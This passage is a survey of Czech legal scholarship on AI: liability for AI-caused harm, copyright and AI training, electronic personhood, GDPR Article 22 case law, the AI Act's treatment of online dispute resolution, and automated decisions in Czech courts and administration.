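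If the doctor could not reasonably have noticed the error, Šustek and Šolc would apply section 2937 to the hospital. They have few alternatives, because Czech courts have refused since the 1990s to apply the rule on business operations to medical treatment itself, and a defect is difficult to prove. But lawyers disagree about whether section 2937 covers things that doctors use in treating a patient. Šustek took the narrower view in an earlier textbook, but he and Šolc now say that this view cannot be taken too far.

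An applicable rule also does not guarantee compensation. A patient may be harmed by an error that no doctor could have spotted, in a hospital that maintained its software and followed the instructions. The hospital then has a good defence under section 2937, and the patient is left with a product liability claim that Šustek and Šolc consider hard to win. They call the overall distribution of losses fair. Someone who thinks the victim of an unavoidable error should be compensated could accept their whole reading of the Code and still conclude that the Code needs changing.

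### Copyright infringement by AI

Copyright raises a different problem because it is unclear whether the AI has done anything wrong at all. In *Otázky odpovědnosti umělé inteligence za zásah do autorského práva* ("Questions of AI's liability for copyright infringement"), Zibner (2019) examines systems that learn from existing works to produce new ones. He describes training as creating a "creative framework", a generic pattern that the system later uses to make its outputs.

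The developer needs a licence or a statutory exception if training counts as using the works, but not if it only extracts ideas, which copyright does not protect. Zibner thought that training was more likely to count as extracting ideas under the Czech law of the time, but he noted that the EU's 2019 copyright directive contains an exception for text and data mining, which would be pointless if mining were not a use. He recommended that the law treat training as a use.

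Assuming an infringement, he rules out the AI as the responsible party because it is not a person in law. He also rules out ordinary users because they usually encounter only the finished framework, not the works behind it. That leaves the people who built the system or ordered the training. Section 17 of the Civil Code supports this by assigning the rights and duties of a non-person to the person to whom they properly belong. If several people caused the damage, they are in principle jointly liable.

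The Copyright Act provides its own remedies, including twice the usual licence fee for unjust enrichment. Damages are harder to claim, because they generally require fault. Zibner argues that the rule on business operations does not apply, because the harm occurs while developers are building the system, before it earns anything. Section 2937 might apply, but it is doubtful whether anyone can own software in the required sense, and the section does not cover cases where people merely use a thing as their tool.

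He therefore proposed a special rule making the system's authors share liability according to their part in creating it, even if only one of them ordered the training. He reasoned that they built the system for this purpose from the start. That may hold for a program designed to compose music, but it is a weaker reason for holding a contributor to a general-purpose model liable for what somebody else later trained it on.

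### The electronic person

When it is difficult to determine who should pay for damage caused by an autonomous system, the law could treat the system itself as a person. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution asked the Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of electronic persons, responsible for the damage they cause. Victims would then have a single defendant and would not have to find out whether the damage was due to the programmer, the owner or the training data. This is less strange than it sounds, since the law already treats some non-human entities, such as companies, as persons.

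Šustek and Šolc object that the idea undermines itself. If an electronic person is a legal fiction, it has no will and can act only through a human representative, but the reason for the proposal is that AI acts without people. A more practical problem is that a robot has no assets unless somebody supplies them. If its owner pays for a fund or insurance, the law could simply require the owner to insure. Hospitals already have to carry insurance and are liable for their employees. The resolution itself accepted that, for now, a human must be liable.

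Alžběta Krausová of the Czech Academy of Sciences examined the proposal against Czech law in 2017. Zibner (2018), in *Akceptace právní osobnosti v případě umělé inteligence* ("Accepting legal personality in the case of artificial intelligence"), cites her for the point that an electronic person would be quite different in nature from a company, and for the idea of a compensation fund. He takes the fund as a sign that the status is mainly about property. The Czech Office of the Government (Úřad vlády ČR, 2018) published a legal analysis by Krausová and others that also shows how difficult AI is to classify. It considered AI as a thing, a product, a service and even a computer virus.

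### Zibner's case for a limited personality

Zibner wants legal personality for a narrower purpose. Under the Czech Copyright Act, only a human can be an author. Zibner thinks some AI products, such as a portrait in Rembrandt's style, meet all the other conditions for protection. He asks whether an AI could have just enough legal personality to be named as their author.

He first separates holding rights from exercising them. A small child can be the author of a drawing without being able to sign a contract about it, so an AI's inability to manage its rights does not rule out its holding them. He then looks at why the law recognises persons. Humans have legal personality by nature, from birth to death, while companies have it because the state granted it to serve human needs. Roman slaves were human beings without legal personality, which shows that "human" and "person" have not always meant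 the same thing.

The case law supports Zibner's argument less than he suggests. Czech courts have denied legal personality to the police, to consortia and to estates not yet passed to heirs. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights held that refusing to register a Romanian association had disproportionately denied it legal personality. Zibner concludes that nothing in these decisions prevents an AI from becoming a legal person. This is true, but none of them concerned software, and the Romanian association consisted of people.

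He rejects the idea of an electronic person because it would not be human and, unlike a company, would have no humans to represent it. He finds a trust fund more useful. In Czech law, a trust fund is property set aside for a purpose and managed by a trustee. It has no owner or full legal personality, but it counts as a separate taxpayer. A trustee could sign licences and collect fees for an AI's works, but the AI still could not be their author, because authorship requires legal personality.

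Zibner's own solution is to place AI among "other legal persons", a loose category in which he also includes trust funds. He gives five grounds:

- AI has a function and can take part in legal relations.
- One reading of section 17 allows courts to treat an unclear entity as a fictional legal person.
- The law can limit a person's rights to suit its nature.
- AI interacts with its surroundings, especially by creating works.
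- Legal persons have a right to personality.

Zibner admits that he chose these criteria himself and that legislators might want more. The last criterion is circular, because an AI benefits from the rights of legal persons only if it already is one. The fourth is too broad, because a robotic mower also interacts with its surroundings. The second is the most useful to a lawyer, but it is a minority reading of section 17, which is usually read as assigning a machine's rights to a person. A year later, Zibner himself used the usual reading to hold developers responsible for infringement. Even on his own view, Parliament would have to amend the Copyright Act.

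In *Legal Personhood*, a review from the same year, Zibner (2018) criticised a book of that title for discussing the ethics of AI personality without working out its limits. His article would limit an AI's personality to holding authorship, which would not help someone injured by an autonomous system.

Polčák (2018), in *Odpovědnost umělé inteligence a informační útvary bez právní subjektivity* ("Liability of AI and information trusts"), discusses whether autonomous systems need specific liability legislation, and the possible use of data trusts. The Czech title describes these trusts as entities without legal personality. That lack disqualifies a trust for Zibner's purpose, but it would be a smaller obstacle for compensation, because a trustee can pay an injured person out of a fund without anyone having to decide whether the machine is a legal person.

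## Automated decisions in courts and public administration

A court or public office can use a computer to carry out a fixed rule, advise a person or make the decision itself.

- With a fixed rule, a programmer writes down every step and the computer follows it. Křepelka's *Artificial Intelligence in the Czech Government* (2025) gives the calculation of Czech property tax as an example. If the result is wrong, somebody can find the faulty step.
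- An advisory system has learned from data. It gives an official or judge a score, a draft or a list of similar cases, and the person decides.
- A deciding system has also learned from data, but its output takes effect without anyone's judgement.

The difference between advice and decision shrinks if the official always follows the advice, and much of the case law is about this problem.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

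Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as quoted in Covington's *EU AI Act and GDPR* (2025). The right applies whether the computer follows a fixed rule or has learned from data.

There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. Under the first two exceptions, the person must at least be able to have a human step in, give their own view and contest the decision.

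Lawyers long disagreed about whether the article bans such decisions or merely gives people a right they have to invoke, a question raised in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*. In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice treated it as a ban in *SCHUFA Holding*, its first major ruling on the article. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the agency would not have to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

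The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, covered in Norton Rose Fulbright's *CJEU* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the system used and how. Giving her a complex formula is not enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or data protection authority must weigh its interest in secrecy against her right to the information. The Advocate General's earlier opinion, covered in Fieldfisher's *What constitutes meaningful information about automated decision-making*, had also sought to balance the two.

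A system's user can meet this standard even if nobody can explain the system's inner workings, by changing one input, running it again and seeing whether the result changes. But a system with hundreds of inputs allows many such comparisons, and the company chooses which ones to show.

### Whether the right protects privacy

Article 22 is part of a data protection law, although it is about how organisations make decisions. In *The Role of Privacy in the Establishment of the Right* (*The Lawyer Quarterly*, 2024), Krištofík asks whether it belongs there. He tests the right in Article 22 against a typology by Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues, which has eight types of privacy and a ninth, informational privacy, that overlaps with all the others.

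Krištofík first argues that replacing a human with a machine does not in itself invade anyone's privacy. If the machine uses the same information in the same way, the person concerned is no more exposed than before. The amount of data changes, however, because a computer can combine far more of it than an official could and infer new facts from it.

He then rules out the types of privacy that protect a person's body, home, communications and property. Automated decisions can affect all of these, but the harm comes from the content of the decision, whether a person or a machine makes it.

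Krištofík's positive argument is about self-censorship. If people know that a bank uses their phone's location to set the interest on a loan, they may avoid certain places or friends. Even if the bank never uses a particular visit against them, they cannot know what counts, so they have to assume that anything might. The same could happen when an authority assesses someone's character, for example before placing a child in their care. Digital records also do not fade, which makes it harder for people to show that they have changed. Krištofík concludes that the right gives people control over information they have already disclosed, and he places it at the intersection of decisional, associational and intellectual privacy. He adds that autonomy and dignity could also justify it.

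The argument is a good reason to limit the data used in decisions, but it fits Article 22 poorly. The article applies when no human is involved, and Krištofík says the absence of a human is not what invades privacy. A loan officer who studies the same location data gives customers the same reason to stay at home, but the article doesn't cover her decision because it is not solely automated. The article does cover a fixed rule that uses only age and income and is applied without a human, though hardly anyone would change their behaviour because of it. Autonomy and dignity better explain the demand for human involvement. Krištofík also offers examples but no measurements to support his prediction that people will censor themselves.

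### Online dispute resolution and online courts

Online dispute resolution (ODR) means settling disputes on a private platform or in an online court with substantial help from technology, which email alone does not provide. In *ODR and Online courts*, Krištofík and Loutocký (2024) examine how the AI Act would affect ODR. They worked from the 2021 draft, which classed systems as high-risk if they help "a judicial authority" to research facts and law and apply the law to a case.

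They argue for reading this broadly enough to include private platforms, because online courts already use the same tools, the boundary between courts and platforms is blurring, and a platform's decision can also change people's rights and obligations. The legislators partly adopted this view. The final Act adds systems used "in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution", but its preamble limits this to proceedings with legal effects for the parties.

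| Tool | Probable status under the final Act |
|---|---|
| Software that applies the law to the facts for a judge | high-risk |
| The same software for a private body whose decision binds the parties | high-risk |
| Software that anonymises judgments or handles office communication | not high-risk |
| A chatbot that helps a driver contest a parking ticket | not high-risk as a justice tool, because the driver uses it |
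| A fixed formula for dividing a couple's property | not an AI system |

Krištofík and Loutocký would have included the last of these. Their example is AssetDivider, an Australian program that divides property according to how much each spouse values each item. They thought even a calculator technically met the draft's broad definition, but the final one requires the system to infer how to produce its output.

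A private platform that issues binding decisions with a high-risk system therefore has to meet much the same requirements as a court. Krištofík and Loutocký consider risk management the central requirement, under which the provider has to keep looking for threats to people's rights and remove them, reduce them or at least inform users about them. It is less clear whether an online shop's own complaints procedure counts as dispute resolution. In courts, according to the preamble, a human must still make the final decision.

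They object most strongly to the duty of human oversight, which they take to require a complete understanding of how the system works. This is practically impossible with machine learning, and they would prefer checks on the results afterwards, as in Canada's directive on automated decisions. But the draft only required overseers to understand the system's "capacities and limitations", and a judge can know that a program often misreads tenancy contracts without knowing why. The final Act requires even less than the draft did.

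Their complaint about appeals is stronger. The draft did not settle whether a person could refuse an automated procedure or appeal to a human, and the final Act has no general right to either. In his privacy article, Krištofík argues that a program should decide first and a human should hear the appeal. If new facts emerge, the court can run the same program again. If the losing party says the program was wrong, a second program helps only if it is better, in which case the court should have used it first. A human judge is different enough to offer a real review, while the program still handles the many cases that nobody appeals.

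### AI and judges

The institute's researchers have written more about courts than about administrative offices. Krištofík (2021) examined automated judging and the right to a fair trial in an article based on his master's thesis. Polčák discussed whether it is legitimate to analyse judgments automatically in *Legitimita automatizovaného zpracování judikatury* ("Legitimacy of the automated processing of case law"). He returned to case law and machine learning in a 2024 book chapter, *Zpracování judikatury prostřednictvím informačních technologií* ("Processing of case law with information technologies").

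Polčák (2024) wrote *Umělá inteligence v justici* ("Artificial intelligence in justice") for readers of *Soudce* ("Judge"). He compares the spread of machine learning with that of internet services in the 1990s, when people understood the technology but could not predict which uses would last. Judges already have to deal with deepfakes and disputes about authorship, though he does not discuss these further. He rejects the idea that machine learning will reach the courts only after today's judges have retired.

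In 2025 he gave the lecture *Etika umělé inteligence v trestní justici a ontologie právních fenoménů* ("The ethics of AI in criminal justice and the ontology of legal phenomena"). Its full title ends with three run-together Czech phrases meaning roughly "one must", "one must not" and "one ought to", so he probably discussed how binding rules differ from ethical advice.

In *Využitie podporných systémov založených na umelej inteligencii v justícii ako porušenie práva* ("The use of AI-based support systems in justice as a violation of the right"), Krištofík (2025) concludes that AI-based support systems need not violate the right to a fair trial if judges evaluate the output critically and openly justify how they use it. His main example is COMPAS, a program American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *State v. Loomis*, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges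 to consider the COMPAS score but not to let it determine the sentence.

*Bias in AI (Supported) Decision Making* (Krištofík, 2025) also uses COMPAS as its main example. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that the program wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. Removing race from the data does not solve this, because an address or the age at first arrest can indicate race.

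Krištofík thinks the European Court of Human Rights already has suitable tests for bias. The subjective test is whether a judge is personally prejudiced, and the objective test is whether there are enough safeguards to exclude legitimate doubt. For an AI system, he would replace the search for prejudice with repeated audits of its decisions, and use certification as a safeguard. The audits should be frequent enough for people to appeal in time if the auditor finds an error. Auditing avoids having to explain the system, since the auditor looks for patterns in many results.

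He sees no need to hold machines to a higher standard than human judges. This is doubtful, because he also points out that automation amplifies bias. A biased program can affect everyone in the country whose case goes through it, not just the people in one prejudiced judge's courtroom. One could accept his tests and still demand a lower error rate before courts use such a system.

### How much AI Czech authorities use

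Křepelka is a law professor at Masaryk University who thanks Polčák, Míšek, Harašta and Myška as faculty colleagues, but there is no sign that he belongs to the institute. Using sources up to October 2024, he found that Czech authorities had mostly used AI for chatbots and internal analysis, though the police had software for facial recognition and fighting cybercrime. A 2023 Interior Ministry survey reported no AI that made decisions or looked for suspicious behaviour, but it did not cover the courts, and Křepelka suspects that many municipalities never answered.

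He blames the slow progress mainly on weak digital administration. In 2024 the Czech Republic ranked 22nd of the 27 EU countries in the United Nations e-government index. People still report their income separately to the tax office, their health insurer and the social security administration, although the three reports use comparable data.

The law is another obstacle. Administrative proceedings almost always need an identifiable official, so Křepelka considers it unlawful to let AI take that official's place without an explicit exception. Sharp, Nešpor and Klimentová (2025), in *Automation of Administrative Proceedings in the Czech Republic*, likewise found no provision for fully automated decisions in the Administrative Procedure Code. The Tax Code allows some automated steps other than decisions, and the tax office must keep a description of the algorithms and selection criteria for at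 least a year after their last use. In late 2024, members of parliament proposed a new section 15a that would have allowed automated steps in administrative proceedings generally, but Sharp and colleagues thought it lacked clarity and safeguards.

Public offices have automated what they can. When a camera records a speeding car, a municipality can send the owner a notice offering to close the case without formal proceedings if the owner pays a fixed sum. Some of these notices name a numbered "Robot" as the person who prepared them. ANAKONDA, an AI application at the Centre for Regional Development, compares invoices, contracts and bank statements in requests for subsidy payments. It fills in a checklist for an employee, who makes the decision.

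Czech courts have adopted AI quickly since Křepelka's research. Malý (2025), in *Umělá inteligence v českém soudnictví* ("Artificial intelligence in the Czech judiciary"), reports that the whole justice system has had free access to Microsoft's Copilot Chat since February 2025, with 2,842 active users that August. Draft internal rules described AI as an aid that cannot replace professional judgement and required users to check its output. Some enthusiasts also used unofficial tools. One of the most common questions from staff was how to use AI effectively to help decide cases, and using a general chatbot this way could count as high-risk.

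Officials now also have a guide from the Office of the Government of the Czech Republic, *Etické a odpovědné využívání AI ve veřejné správě* (2026) ("Ethical and responsible use of AI in public administration"). Masaryk University is not among the organisations that wrote it.

### The case for automation

The most obvious benefit of automation is speed. Sharp and colleagues report that ANAKONDA cuts a check that took four to eight hours to a few minutes, and Křepelka writes that complex Czech court cases can last up to a decade. Faster and cheaper procedures also improve access to justice, since few people will spend years suing over a small claim, such as one for a faulty washing machine. Automation can also make decisions more consistent, which matters because two people with the same claim should not get different results from different officials.

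Some of these benefits do not require machine learning. A fixed rule is just as fast and more predictable, and officials can explain it, so it is usually the better choice where the law leaves no discretion. Learned systems are more useful for messy material such as letters, contracts and evidence. Polčák's *Umělá inteligence ve správní praxi* ("Artificial intelligence in administrative practice", 2024) examines text generators, legal information systems and systems that make predictions from evidence. Křepelka cites Polčák to support the view that AI will soon describe and assess the facts of routine cases better than people do.

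Křepelka also plays down the objection that nobody can see inside an AI system, because nobody can see inside an official's brain either. That is true, but the law requires officials to give reasons that a higher authority can check against the evidence and the statute. An AI system that produces only a score gives no such reasons, and one that writes a fluent justification may have reached its result some other way.

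### A refused benefit claim

A benefits office might use a learned model to flag claims for refusal and have an official sign each refusal. Whether the decision is automated depends on what the official does before signing. If she reads the file, has the authority to disagree and sometimes does, the model's output is only advice. If she signs 200 refusals a day, which leaves less than two and a half minutes for each, and has never changed one, her signature is probably a formality. *SCHUFA* supports this conclusion, although the score in that case came from a separate company.

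A solely automated decision on a benefit is probably unlawful. The office would need a law that authorises automation, because a benefit is not a contract and consent is hardly free when someone needs the money. The Administrative Procedure Code does not authorise it.

The office must give the claimant reasons in either case. Under the Code, a refusal must set out the grounds, the evidence and how the official assessed it, and must respond to the claimant's objections. If the decision is automated, the claimant can also demand the information described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation even when a human makes the final decision, but only for high-risk systems. These include systems that assess eligibility for benefits, though the main rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

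A score of 0.87 cannot provide these reasons, because no benefits law makes a high score a ground for refusal. Learning that the claimant's address raised the score does not help much either. The official can, however, use the score to decide where to look. If she then finds undeclared income above the legal limit, that income is the reason for refusal, and the claimant can dispute it without knowing anything about the model. She has to approve the claim if she finds nothing.

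Even then, using the model may be unfair. If it flags mostly immigrants, officials will examine immigrants' claims more closely and find more of their mistakes, while similar mistakes by other claimants go unnoticed. Each refusal could be correct and well reasoned, so an individual appeal is unlikely to reveal the pattern. The office would need repeated audits like those Krištofík proposes for courts. In 2020, a Dutch court stopped the use of SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, partly because outsiders could not check how it selected people.
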